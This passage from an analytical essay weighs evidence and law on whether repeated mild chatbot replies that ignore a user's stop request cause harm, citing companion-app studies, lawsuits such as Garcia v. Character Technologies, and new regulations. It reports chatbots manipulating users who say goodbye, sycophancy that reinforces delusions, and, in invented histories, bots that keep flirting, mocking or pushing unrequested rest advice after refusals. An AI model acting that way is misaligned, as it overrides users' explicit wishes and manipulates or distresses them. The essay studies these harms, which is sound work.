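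Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one bad reply makes later ones worse. In each of about 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored at least 7, replaced it with a calmer one, and continued the conversation from there. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in the unchanged version. Scores stayed about 0.4 of a point lower over five further turns, with no clear sign that the difference was fading. This is good evidence that a bad reply does make later ones worse, which is consistent with a model taking its own earlier replies as input. The experiment can't show that the replies caused distress, because the users were simulated and couldn't feel any.

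SIM-VAIL also measures a mostly different kind of harm, the reinforcement of illness, such as when a chatbot agrees with a delusion or helps to plan something reckless. The simulated users were asking for these replies, whereas the woman had refused the remarks about her weight. The researchers had also instructed the simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, which may explain some of the rise in the scores. It can't explain all of it, because simulated users without a vulnerability got less concerning replies when they made the same kinds of request.

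The scoring method limits the result further. The model that scored each exchange was given it without the earlier ones, so a rising score means that the later replies were more worrying in themselves. Thirty equally mild remarks would all get the same score, even if the user found the thirtieth unbearable. SIM-VAIL shows that conversations can deteriorate, but mild replies can amount to harassment even if they never get worse.

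### Weeks of ordinary use

Trials with people can measure feelings, and some have lasted about as long as the woman's three weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-semester university students, who were randomly assigned to spend two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student reported feeling less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

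*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a less encouraging result. CESifo, an economic research network based in Munich, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. Talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation itself but lonelier. If that is right, a user's enjoyment of talking to a companion chatbot is weak evidence that it did her no harm.

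Neither result would help the woman much, because loneliness differs from distress at being told about one's weight, and both results concern talking to a chatbot in general. A company could accept that its product leaves some people lonelier and still deny that any particular kind of reply was to blame.

The trial in Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, comes a little closer because it varied how the chatbot behaved. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use a general-purpose assistant for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the assistant, about eleven per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with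 other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that some of these conditions affected the outcomes. The updated analysis found no significant effects of any of them, although the conversations did differ between conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

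The researchers assigned the version of the chatbot at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so this result doesn't show that more chatting does more damage. Lonely people may chat more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one. None of the conditions involved a chatbot that kept doing something the user had refused, so the lack of an effect doesn't count against the woman's complaint either.

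### One message after a goodbye

Companion chatbots do one mildly unwelcome thing often enough for researchers to have tested it directly. When a user says goodbye, some of them try to keep the conversation going. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Flourish, a wellness app, never tried to hold on to the user. The other five did so in 374 of 1,000 farewells:

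| App | Farewells that met with a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Few people would object to hearing a mild reply like "You're leaving already?" once, but users say goodbye often. At Replika's rate, someone who said goodbye every evening for three weeks could expect six or seven manipulative replies, assuming the rate is the same for established users as for the new accounts in the test.

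In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion-style chatbot for fifteen minutes, chose a farewell message, and received one of six replies at random. People who received an ordinary goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average, compared with 3.6 when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing and 1.6 when it pretended to grab them by the arm.

Participants also rated how angry, guilty, curious or entertained they had felt. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, while enjoyment and guilt did not. This finding is less certain, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the anger. Even so, the experiment shows that a single unwelcome reply from a chatbot can annoy people, and that they may respond by writing more. If a company cited the woman's long replies as proof that she enjoyed the conversation,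 its argument would be weak.

Her politeness would also be weak evidence that she wasn't distressed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave, but only 15% reacted negatively, and 43% were polite. One user reassured a chatbot that was pleading not to be left alone. Another offered to come back after eight that evening, even after the chatbot pretended to grab them. Someone reading a chat history for signs of distress could easily miss it in users like these.

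A further experiment compared the replies by severity. 1,137 adults only read a short exchange, then rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 48 after the remark about leaving already, a difference that chance could easily explain. It was 70 after the chatbot begged the user to stay and 74 after it pretended to grab them. People noticed that the mild remark was manipulative, but it hardly changed what they meant to do.

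That pattern suggests that mild messages do very little and severe ones do a lot, which is what a company would hope for. But each person saw only one message, so the experiment can't show whether a seventh "You're leaving already?" in three weeks has as little effect as the first. Another of the experiments found that people were no more responsive after fifteen minutes of chat than after five, but it didn't test relationships that had lasted months.

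Some people also take a single message much harder than others. One participant, writing on Reddit, compared the chatbot's reply to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her. A court can learn little from an average across a thousand people about someone with that history, or about a woman who has had an eating disorder.

### Small nudges over eight weeks

In the best available test of whether a chatbot's small effects add up, which concerned political opinion, they did not. The case for harassment by mild replies often rests on the assumption that they do, so that thirty remarks should hurt a lot even if each one hurts only a little.

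In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and each person in one of those groups then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

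| What people experienced | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Measured in standard deviations, eight weeks of nudging had less than a tenth of the effect of one direct conversation. Anyone who argues that a chatbot's mild replies must add up to something serious just because there are many of them has to explain this result.

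A simple model shows how it can happen. Suppose that each day's remarks add an amount *x* to a person's distress, and that a share *k* of yesterday's distress is still there today:

distress today = *k* × (distress yesterday) + *x*

If the remarks continue daily, distress climbs towards *x* / (1 − *k*) and then levels off, where *x* is the distress caused by one day's remarks and *k* is the share that carries over to the next day. If 30% carries over, distress never exceeds about 1.4 times the effect of a single day. If 90% carries over, it reaches 8.5 times that effect after eighteen days and is still rising. Whether mild remarks accumulate therefore depends much more on how fast the distress from each one fades than on how mild the remark is. None of the trials described here measured how fast distress from a chatbot's remarks fades.

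The model also gives every day's remarks the same effect, *x*. But *x* may shrink as people get used to the remarks, or it may grow if each remark after a refusal hurts more than the last because it shows that refusing is useless.

The persuasion result may not apply to distress. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and an economic policy may not come up often, so some people may have seen very few of its arguments. The persuasion was also covert, so people who didn't notice it had nothing to be upset about, whereas the woman noticed the remarks and told the chatbot to stop.

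Opinion and distress also behave differently. Influences unrelated to the chatbot, such as news, friends and party loyalty, help keep a person's political views stable, but they don't steady a person's mood in the same way. An argument that fails to persuade can still be infuriating, especially the tenth time, and a trial that measured only opinion would record that as no effect. So the experiment is a strong reason not to assume that small effects add up, but it is weak evidence that mild remarks about a person's body do no harm.

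### Machines that criticise people

There is some evidence about distress from experiments in which a machine is unpleasant to people, but most of these experiments are short and their results don't all agree.

*Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014) reports an early set of experiments with a text-based dialogue system. People were in a better mood after talking to a version with a negative emotional profile than after talking to a neutral version, and they enjoyed the conversation more. All of them knew that they were talking to a machine. Perhaps they found the negative version funny, or at least less dull. In another experiment, the system paid attention to one of two people in a conversation and ignored the other. The ignored person noticed, but rated the system's ability to hold an enjoyable chat about the same as the other person did.

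These results support the idea that people take less offence when they know nobody means it. But a negative emotional profile is not the same as an insult, and a novelty that amuses people for one session may become tiresome over three weeks.

*A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019) reports the experiment closest to repeated mild criticism. People played 35 rounds of a competitive game against a humanoid robot that made periodic comments, either encouraging or discouraging. The robot followed a script and played equally well in both conditions, so the tone of its comments was the main difference. People who heard the discouraging comments played less rationally and thought worse of the robot. A machine's repeated remarks can therefore affect people who know it is a machine. But playing a game badly is very different from being distressed, and trash talk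 is a normal part of many games.

*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) described an online experiment that randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot with aggressive, friendly or self-deprecating humour, a serious chatbot, or a control version. The experiment was designed to test a theory of chatbot personality, but the same set-up could easily be used to measure whether people mind the aggressive jokes, and whether they mind them more in the third week than on the first day.

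The robot's discouraging remarks are closest to the woman's case because they were repeated. But the experiment did not compare people who heard five remarks with people who heard thirty. The robot's script was also fixed in advance, so objecting could not stop the remarks. A user who asks a chatbot to stop and hears the same thing again the next evening is in a different position.

### The missing experiment

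To show that repeated replies caused distress, a study would have to vary the number of mild remarks and whether they follow a request to stop, while keeping the remarks the same. No such study seems to exist, although the parts of its design exist separately.

Researchers could ask each participant to name a subject they would rather not hear about from a chatbot. For ethical reasons, the subject should be minor, such as an untidy desk or a coffee habit. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would then tell the chatbot to stop mentioning the subject, while the others would say something neutral about it. Over the next three weeks, the chatbot would remark on the subject zero, six, or thirty times, with the number randomly assigned to each participant. Other people would check beforehand that every remark was mild.

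It would be important for the people who got six remarks to receive the worst of the thirty among them. If only the worst message matters, the groups with six and thirty should then be equally distressed. If repetition matters, the group with thirty should be worse off. And if repetition matters mainly after a refusal, the gap between six and thirty should be wider among those who had asked the chatbot to stop. Writing *D* for average distress, the size of that extra effect is:

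(*D*₃₀ − *D*₆ after a stop request) − (*D*₃₀ − *D*₆ without one)

Participants would need to rate their mood every day, and again some weeks after the remarks ended, to show how quickly the distress fades. This is practical. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers had people either talk to Replika or play word games for 21 days. They surveyed them at the start, at the end and in between, and collected the chats of those who agreed to share them. With both the chats and the ratings, a researcher could check what the chatbot said before each change in mood.

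The study would need a large but manageable number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small, the four groups with six or thirty remarks would need about 785 people each, or 3,140 in total, almost exactly as many as in the covert persuasion trial. The effect in that trial would be too small for this study to detect reliably, since even a simple comparison of two groups would need more than 13,000 people in each. The researchers should also decide in advance which participants they expect to suffer most. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, but that looking for subgroups afterwards often produces unreliable findings.

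Two problems would remain. People must be free to leave, and those most upset by the remarks will probably leave first, which would make the group with thirty remarks look calmer than it was. The researchers would have to treat departures as an outcome and try to survey the people who had left. Remarks about a coffee habit will also upset people less than remarks about their weight, so a small effect in the experiment would not rule out a large one for the woman.

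A company could avoid most of the ethical difficulty by giving a random half of its users a version of its chatbot that reliably obeys stop requests for a month, and comparing their distress with that of the other half. No user would be treated worse than they are now, and the topics would be ones that users had actually asked the chatbot to drop.

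## Holding the company responsible

Even if the woman could prove that thirty remarks about her weight had made her ill, she could not sue the chatbot, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. She would have to sue the company over something it did, such as designing the app, advertising it, or leaving it unchanged after she complained.

Companies have sometimes argued that they are not responsible for what their chatbots say. After its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares, Air Canada made this argument in 2024 and lost. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, a German court has also rejected a company's argument that its chatbot was a third party. The court banned the chatbot's false claims but allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court because the issue was new. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars companies that develop or use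 an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or that the harm was foreseeable.

The company will therefore probably have to answer for what its chatbot wrote, but the woman still needs a legal basis for her claim. Besides harassment, she could claim intentional infliction of emotional distress, negligence, defective design or a violation of consumer protection law. Lawyers have mostly brought these claims against chatbot companies after a suicide or a killing, so how they would apply to polite remarks about lunch is partly guesswork.

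### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most informative ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerns a companion chatbot. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied technology to the company. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but the judge let most of it go ahead. As in the British Gas case, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true.

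| Issue | What the court decided in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Free speech | It was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech |
| Product status | The app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it |
| Negligence | The claim could go ahead, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk |
| Failure to warn | The claim could go ahead |
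| Consumer protection | The claim could go ahead, partly because characters allegedly insisted they were real people |
| Emotional distress | The claim failed, and Garcia could not amend it |

The claims against Google also survived, which matters because many companion apps run on another company's model. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the chatbot's design, supplied computing power suited to the chatbot company's needs, and knew from its own research that such models were dangerous. The judge contrasted this with the services Twitter offers to the general public. A supplier that sold the same model to anyone would therefore have a better defence than Google did.

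In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle the case without a trial, and the court dismissed the lawsuit but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

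Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. The 2025 ruling remains useful, but it is one trial judge's view of untested allegations, and other judges do not have to follow it.

### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

Intentional infliction of emotional distress seems the closest claim to harassment, but it is probably the hardest to win when the replies are mild. In Florida, a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally or recklessly engaged in extreme and outrageous conduct that caused severe emotional distress. Under a widely followed summary of American law, outrageous conduct must go "beyond all possible bounds of decency", and insults and annoyances don't qualify, so recommending the lighter of two lunches would fall far short.

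A series of acts can be outrageous as a whole. In *GTE Southwest v. Bruce* (1999), three employees sued over a supervisor who had sworn at them, threatened them and charged at them for more than two years. The Texas Supreme Court held that judges should assess repeated acts of abuse together. It added that people must often tolerate occasional abuse, but not a regular pattern that continues despite their objections. The English approach in *Iqbal* is similar. The point about objections would help the woman, but the supervisor's individual acts were much worse than anything her chatbot wrote.

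She would have a better argument if the company knew she was vulnerable. American courts can find conduct outrageous because the defendant knew the person was unusually susceptible to distress and carried on anyway. Thirty remarks about weight to someone recovering from an eating disorder might qualify as outrageous even if the same remarks to another user would not.

However, she would also have to prove intention or recklessness. A note in the chatbot's memory about her illness may not show that anyone at the company consciously ignored a risk. It would be much stronger evidence if staff had read an email to the help centre and done nothing about it.

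In *Garcia*, the emotional distress claim failed for two reasons. First, the judge wrote that outrageous conduct in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact, and Setzer had only used the app through his phone and other devices. She cited an earlier decision that even obscene comments and verbal invitations for sex were not enough. Second, she found that the conduct was directed at Setzer and that his mother was not present. A user who sued over messages she had received herself would avoid the second problem, but the first would probably defeat her claim in Florida, because a chatbot cannot touch anyone. Other states generally put less weight on physical contact.

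English law is even less helpful. In *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the equivalent claim requires an intention to cause at least severe distress, and that recklessness is not enough. The claimant must also have suffered physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness. A user in England complaining of mild replies would do better to rely on the Protection from Harassment Act 1997.

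### Negligence

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the company owed her a duty to take care, that it failed to do so, and that this caused damage the law recognises. She doesn't have to show that anyone meant any harm.

The judge accepted that Garcia could rely on a Florida rule that someone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and is in a position to control it, must take reasonable precautions. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies knew the risks of its chatbot and released it anyway. She could not rely on the kind of duty a hospital owes to a confined patient, because the company had no custody of her son.

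Repetition would help the woman show that the company was careless, even if each remark was mild. A company might take reasonable care and still fail to prevent one remark about weight after a stop request, because no current model follows every instruction. Thirty such remarks suggest that it never built a reliable way to save stop requests, or never tested the one it had. If other users had complained about the same problem, the company could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

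Her main difficulty would be the type of harm she suffered. English courts award damages for negligently caused distress only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness or follows from some other injury. Florida generally requires a physical impact or physical symptoms. Garcia did not face this problem in the same way, because her son had died. A user who felt ashamed and anxious for three weeks would probably lose. She would have a serious case if her eating disorder returned and put her in hospital, and she could show that the replies contributed to the relapse.

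A recent social media verdict suggests that a jury can accept a claim about harm that builds up over time. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that had harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Addiction comes from repeated use, so the claimants presumably did not need to identify one especially harmful video. But a feature that keeps people watching is quite different from a chatbot that repeats something a user has refused, and the verdict doesn't show how a jury would treat mere distress.

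### Defective design

Product liability can be easier to prove than negligence because, in many American states, a claimant can win by showing that a product was defective, even if the company was careful. Courts developed these rules for physical goods such as cars and water heaters. They have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, which is a problem for a claim about a chatbot's replies.

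The judge in *Garcia* dealt with this by separating the app's design from its content. The characters' statements about sex or suicide were content. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and the user's inability to exclude indecent material. That inability is very close to a failed stop request, so the woman could also complain that the app gave her no reliable way to exclude a subject.

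She would often also need to show that a better design was practical. She could point to the companion N.E.K.O, which waits longer before repeating an invitation that a user has declined. Guo and colleagues also describe a separate step that removes barred material before the model writes a reply. The company could answer that mentions of weight are harder to block than an invitation to a game, and that a strict block might also have stopped the chatbot from giving her the calorie count she asked for.

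Google has challenged the distinction between design and content in a lawsuit over the suicide of someone who used Gemini, its general-purpose assistant. In May 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss the case, arguing that although the complaint described design choices, the claims were really about the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). There seems to be no published ruling on that motion.

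Changing the subject of the remarks tests Google's argument. If the woman objects that the app ignores refusals, she could object equally to thirty remarks on her coffee habit, which suggests that her complaint concerns the design. But remarks about coffee would probably not have made her ill, so Google could reply that the words did the damage. In *Garcia*, the judge accepted that the conversations may have harmed Setzer, but wrote that these conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". By that reasoning, a claim can concern the design even if the injury came through words.

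Lawsuits against OpenAI may test how far this reasoning extends. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge ordered that a group of state cases be coordinated. National Law Review reports that there are twelve cases and that the claimants blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" for reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user, runs through many replies, and any one of them would often look mild. A ruling on it could therefore be a good guide to how courts will treat harm that accumulates, though less so for unwelcome replies, because people often enjoy flattery.

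These cases are still at an early stage. The coordination order did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. That decision was about the suit's overlap with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

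The woman had no physical injury, which would be a problem here too, because American product claims usually require one. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so it could apply to a companion app released next year but probably not to the version that produced the thirty remarks.

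### Consumer protection

Consumer law probably fits mild replies best, because the claim can be about a promise the company broke. In the coded history, the chatbot apologised, promised not to mention the woman's weight, and mentioned it again the same day. Some reviewers in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues received sexual advances after choosing a setting or typing a command that was supposed to prevent them. A company that advertises such a control and knows it doesn't work may be deceiving its customers, even if the chatbot writes politely.

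A chatbot's own promise is less certain to count as the company's. The Canadian and German decisions suggest that it could, but they concerned false information, and a court might treat "I won't mention it again" as just part of the conversation. The woman would have a stronger case if the company had made a similar promise on its website or in the app's settings. Repeated mentions would help her show that the promise was false, because a single one could be a glitch.

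Even if she won, she might receive little. Florida's consumer law requires actual damages, which courts generally measure as the difference in value between what the customer paid for and what she got. Character.AI's premium service cost $9.99 a month at the time of the *Garcia* case. At that price, damages for three weeks of faulty service would be about $7, and a user of the free version might get nothing.

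Many consumer laws also ban unfair practices that do not deceive anyone. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer regulator, set out a test that still influences this area of law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A small harm to many people can be substantial, so a chatbot that annoys millions of users could meet that part of the test. But the Commission wrote that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough. It allowed for exceptions in extreme cases and compared them to the ban on harassing calls by debt collectors.

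State authorities can bring such cases without relying on one customer's losses. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). If a court counted each of thirty unwelcome replies as a separate wilful violation, the penalty for one user would be $60,000. The court could instead treat the misleading advertisement as the violation, and then the number of replies would not affect the penalty.

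Public enforcement also has an advantage if the company goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy ordinarily pauses private lawsuits against an American company, but a state can continue a case to enforce its laws. Collecting any money is harder, since the state may have to compete with other creditors.

### Free speech

In the United States, a chatbot company is likely to argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's replies. The judge in *Garcia* held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, even though a chatbot has no constitutional rights. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. The judge replied that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a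 platform leaves decisions to an AI model.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force. People can value a text and learn from it however it was produced, so their right to read it need not depend on its author. A company may also make expressive choices when it trains a model and writes its persona. But this argument could hurt the company in a case about unwelcome replies, because the more firmly it insists that it chose what the chatbot would express, the easier it becomes to argue that it intended the remarks.

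The woman has a better answer than the one in *Garcia*, because she is the listener and doesn't want to hear the chatbot's replies. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders who received advertisements they considered sexually provocative order the sender to stop all further mail. The sender's right to communicate did not include forcing its material on someone who had refused it. *Rowan* concerned a specific statute and mail sent to people's homes, so a court might not extend it to an app the user opens herself. It would be more useful for defending a new law on stop requests than for winning a claim without such a law.

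Later cases have not settled the issue. In *Starbuck v. Google* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a defamation claim over false statements that Google's AI allegedly made about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. The decision shows that a company can face a lawsuit over AI output, but defamation is a long-standing exception to free speech, and polite remarks about weight are not defamatory. Free speech is also at issue in a suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

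### Consent and role-play

A company could also argue that the user consented to the replies by accepting the terms of service or by asking for a role-play. This is a good defence for a single cruel line in a scene the user had written. It is much weaker for replies that continue after the user has refused them, because she has withdrawn any consent. Accepting terms that warn that a chatbot may sometimes be offensive would not ordinarily mean agreeing that it can ignore requests to stop.

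The defence is weaker still against children, who can usually cancel contracts they made while under age. Garcia cancelled any contract her son had made with the company, and the judge allowed her claim for the return of his payments to go ahead. For adults, the terms may matter more in practical ways. They often limit damages or require private arbitration, which could prevent a user with a reasonable claim from taking it to a jury.

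### The user could have left

The woman opened the app every evening, and a company would surely argue in court that she could have deleted it. In an American negligence case, that argument would usually bear on how much of the damage was her own fault. Many states would reduce her award by that share. Florida also generally awards nothing to someone more than half to blame. Her ability to leave also matters under the Federal Trade Commission's test, because consumers can reasonably avoid many harms by switching to another product.

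As with the clinical tests, the argument is weaker if the user has become strongly attached to a companion chatbot, especially if the company wanted her to. It is weaker still if the app tried to keep her talking whenever she said goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues found five apps doing.

She could also argue that asking for the remarks to stop was a reasonable way to avoid the harm, because she was trying to end the one thing that upset her and keep the rest of what she was paying for. Jurors might still ask why she didn't leave after the tenth remark, so she would need to explain why she stayed.

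### No employee knew

If nobody at the company had read the chat, that matters more for some claims than for others. It seriously weakens a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires at least recklessness. It matters much less in negligence, where the company can be liable for what it should have known, and strict product liability does not depend on knowledge at all. The English harassment Act also covers those who ought to have known, and the provisional views in *Ferguson* make it hard for a company to avoid liability by pointing to its internal organisation.

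OpenAI has used a version of this defence in the Florida State University litigation, where it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is more persuasive about a third person's secret plan than about an unwelcome reply. The woman had explicitly told the chatbot what she wanted it to stop doing, and the company kept a record of her request and the replies.

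A company with a hundred million users can fairly object that its staff cannot read every chat, and that many users would hate it if they did. But staff probably don't need to read the chat if the company's software can recognise a refusal and act on it. If the company knows that its software often fails to do this, it knows about the risk even if it has never heard of the user being harassed.

### Rules written for chatbots

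All of these claims adapt older law. Legislators and regulators have also written rules that apply to companion chatbots or manipulative AI, and some of these rules take account of repetition or time.

| Rule | Single outputs | Repetition or time |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | Suicide and self-harm content; sexually explicit images for known minors | A reminder to known minors at least every three hours to take a break |
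| EU ban on manipulative AI | One output could count if it used a banned technique and was likely to cause significant harm | Harm can accumulate |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Verbal abuse; encouraging self-harm or suicide | Inducing emotional dependency; perhaps other harmful interaction |

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. The law might therefore cover a general-purpose assistant if people can use it as a companion. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled.

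The law does not require a chatbot to obey a stop request. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that requirement. The law requires the three-hour reminder only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The reminder also addresses only long sessions, so it would not prevent a chatbot from making two remarks an evening for three weeks.

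People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That would solve the problem of small damages, but the woman would first have to show a violation. She might argue that diet advice to someone with an eating disorder is self-harm content, but a remark that a photo makes her look slimmer would be hard to fit into that category.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. The Act's introductory text refers to harms "that may be accumulated over time", and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices include cumulative effects among the factors for judging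 whether harm is significant. A regulator could therefore consider three weeks of replies together, and would not have to prove that the company intended the harm.

As well as causing accumulated harm, the system must have impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision and led her to do something she would not otherwise have done. Thirty remarks that pushed the woman into a dangerous diet might qualify if they involved a manipulative technique, but remarks that only made her miserable probably would not. The guidelines do not bind courts. The AI Act leaves fines to public authorities, so she would have to seek compensation by other means.

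China's measures come closest to covering harassment directly. Five government bodies published them on April 10, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and they took effect on July 15. Providers must not let their chatbots verbally abuse users or otherwise injure their dignity and mental health. The measures also prohibit emotional dependency that could distort a user's real relationships, and emotional manipulation that leads to irrational decisions or infringes the user's rights (World Internet Conference, 2026).

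A filter that checks each message separately could look for verbal abuse, since a single message may be abusive. Emotional dependency usually develops over many conversations, so a provider would have to look at more than one message to notice it. The chatbot's thirty remarks to the woman are not verbal abuse in the ordinary sense, and they drive her away more than they make her dependent. Her best argument would be that politely ignoring a refusal for three weeks is another harmful way of treating a user. The wording seems broad enough to allow that argument, but it leaves the decision to the regulator and does not specify how many unwelcome replies are too many.

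## Four chat histories judged by the tests

The facts vary more in the four chat histories below than in the case of the woman and her weight, which makes the tests easier to compare. The histories are invented, but each resembles something real users have described.

### The constructed histories

In history A, Ruth uses a companion chatbot that she has set to act as a friend. On 1 June 2026 she tells it not to flirt with her. Between 2 and 22 June it sends her 30 flirtatious messages on 19 days, 12 of them as notifications while the app is closed. Typical messages are "Goodnight, gorgeous" and "I know you said friends, but I can dream". Ruth repeats her request on 8 and 15 June. On 12 June she emails the company's help centre, which sends only an automatic acknowledgement. Of the 30 messages, 17 come after that email. She writes in her diary that she dreads looking at her phone, and she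 is sleeping badly. She keeps using the chatbot because she has told nobody else about her divorce.

In history B, Owen, an accountant, uses a general-purpose assistant for spreadsheets and emails. On 7 September 2026 he mentions a tiring week, and it suggests that he rest or see a counsellor. He asks it to stop giving him that kind of advice. Between then and 16 October, it adds similar advice to 42 of its 260 answers. It corrects a formula and adds "Now get some rest". Under a draft email about invoices it writes "You're carrying a lot. Have you thought about talking to someone?" Owen repeats his request six times. He has never mentioned wanting to harm himself, and he says the advice makes him feel like a patient.

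History C takes place on a social media platform that runs a bot that comments, unasked, on users' posts. In March and April 2026 the bot comments on 24 of Ling's 40 posts, although it comments on only about one post in a hundred across the platform. Under a photo of a collapsed cake it writes "Michelin is on the phone". When she fails her driving test, it writes "Another great day for road safety". On 9 March, after the fourth comment, she asks it in a public reply to stop, but it posts twenty more. Users cannot block the bot. Colleagues start repeating its jokes to her, and she stops posting photos of herself.

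In history D, Marcus, a surveyor, believes he can predict earthquakes from radio static. From 5 January to 18 May 2026 he discusses this with a general-purpose assistant, which flatters or agrees with him in 310 of its 640 replies. It tells him "Most experts would need years to see this" and, when he mentions his brother's doubts, "Trust your own judgement". Marcus gives 85 of these replies a thumbs-up and objects to none. In May he stops sleeping, resigns from his job and spends his savings on equipment. On 18 May his brother takes him to hospital.

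| History | Continuity | Unwelcomeness | Gravity | Distress | Threat | Company knowledge | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: companion flirts with Ruth | 30 messages in three weeks | Clear, after three requests and an email | Moderate | Dread and poor sleep, with a diary | None | Her email of 12 June | Hard, because she is attached to it |
| B: assistant advises Owen to rest | 42 replies in under six weeks | Clear, after seven requests | Low | Irritation and some humiliation | None | Only what its software received | Easy |
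| C: bot mocks Ling's posts | 24 comments in two months | Clear from 9 March | Low to moderate, because others can read it | Embarrassment | None | Her public reply to the bot | Only by leaving the platform |
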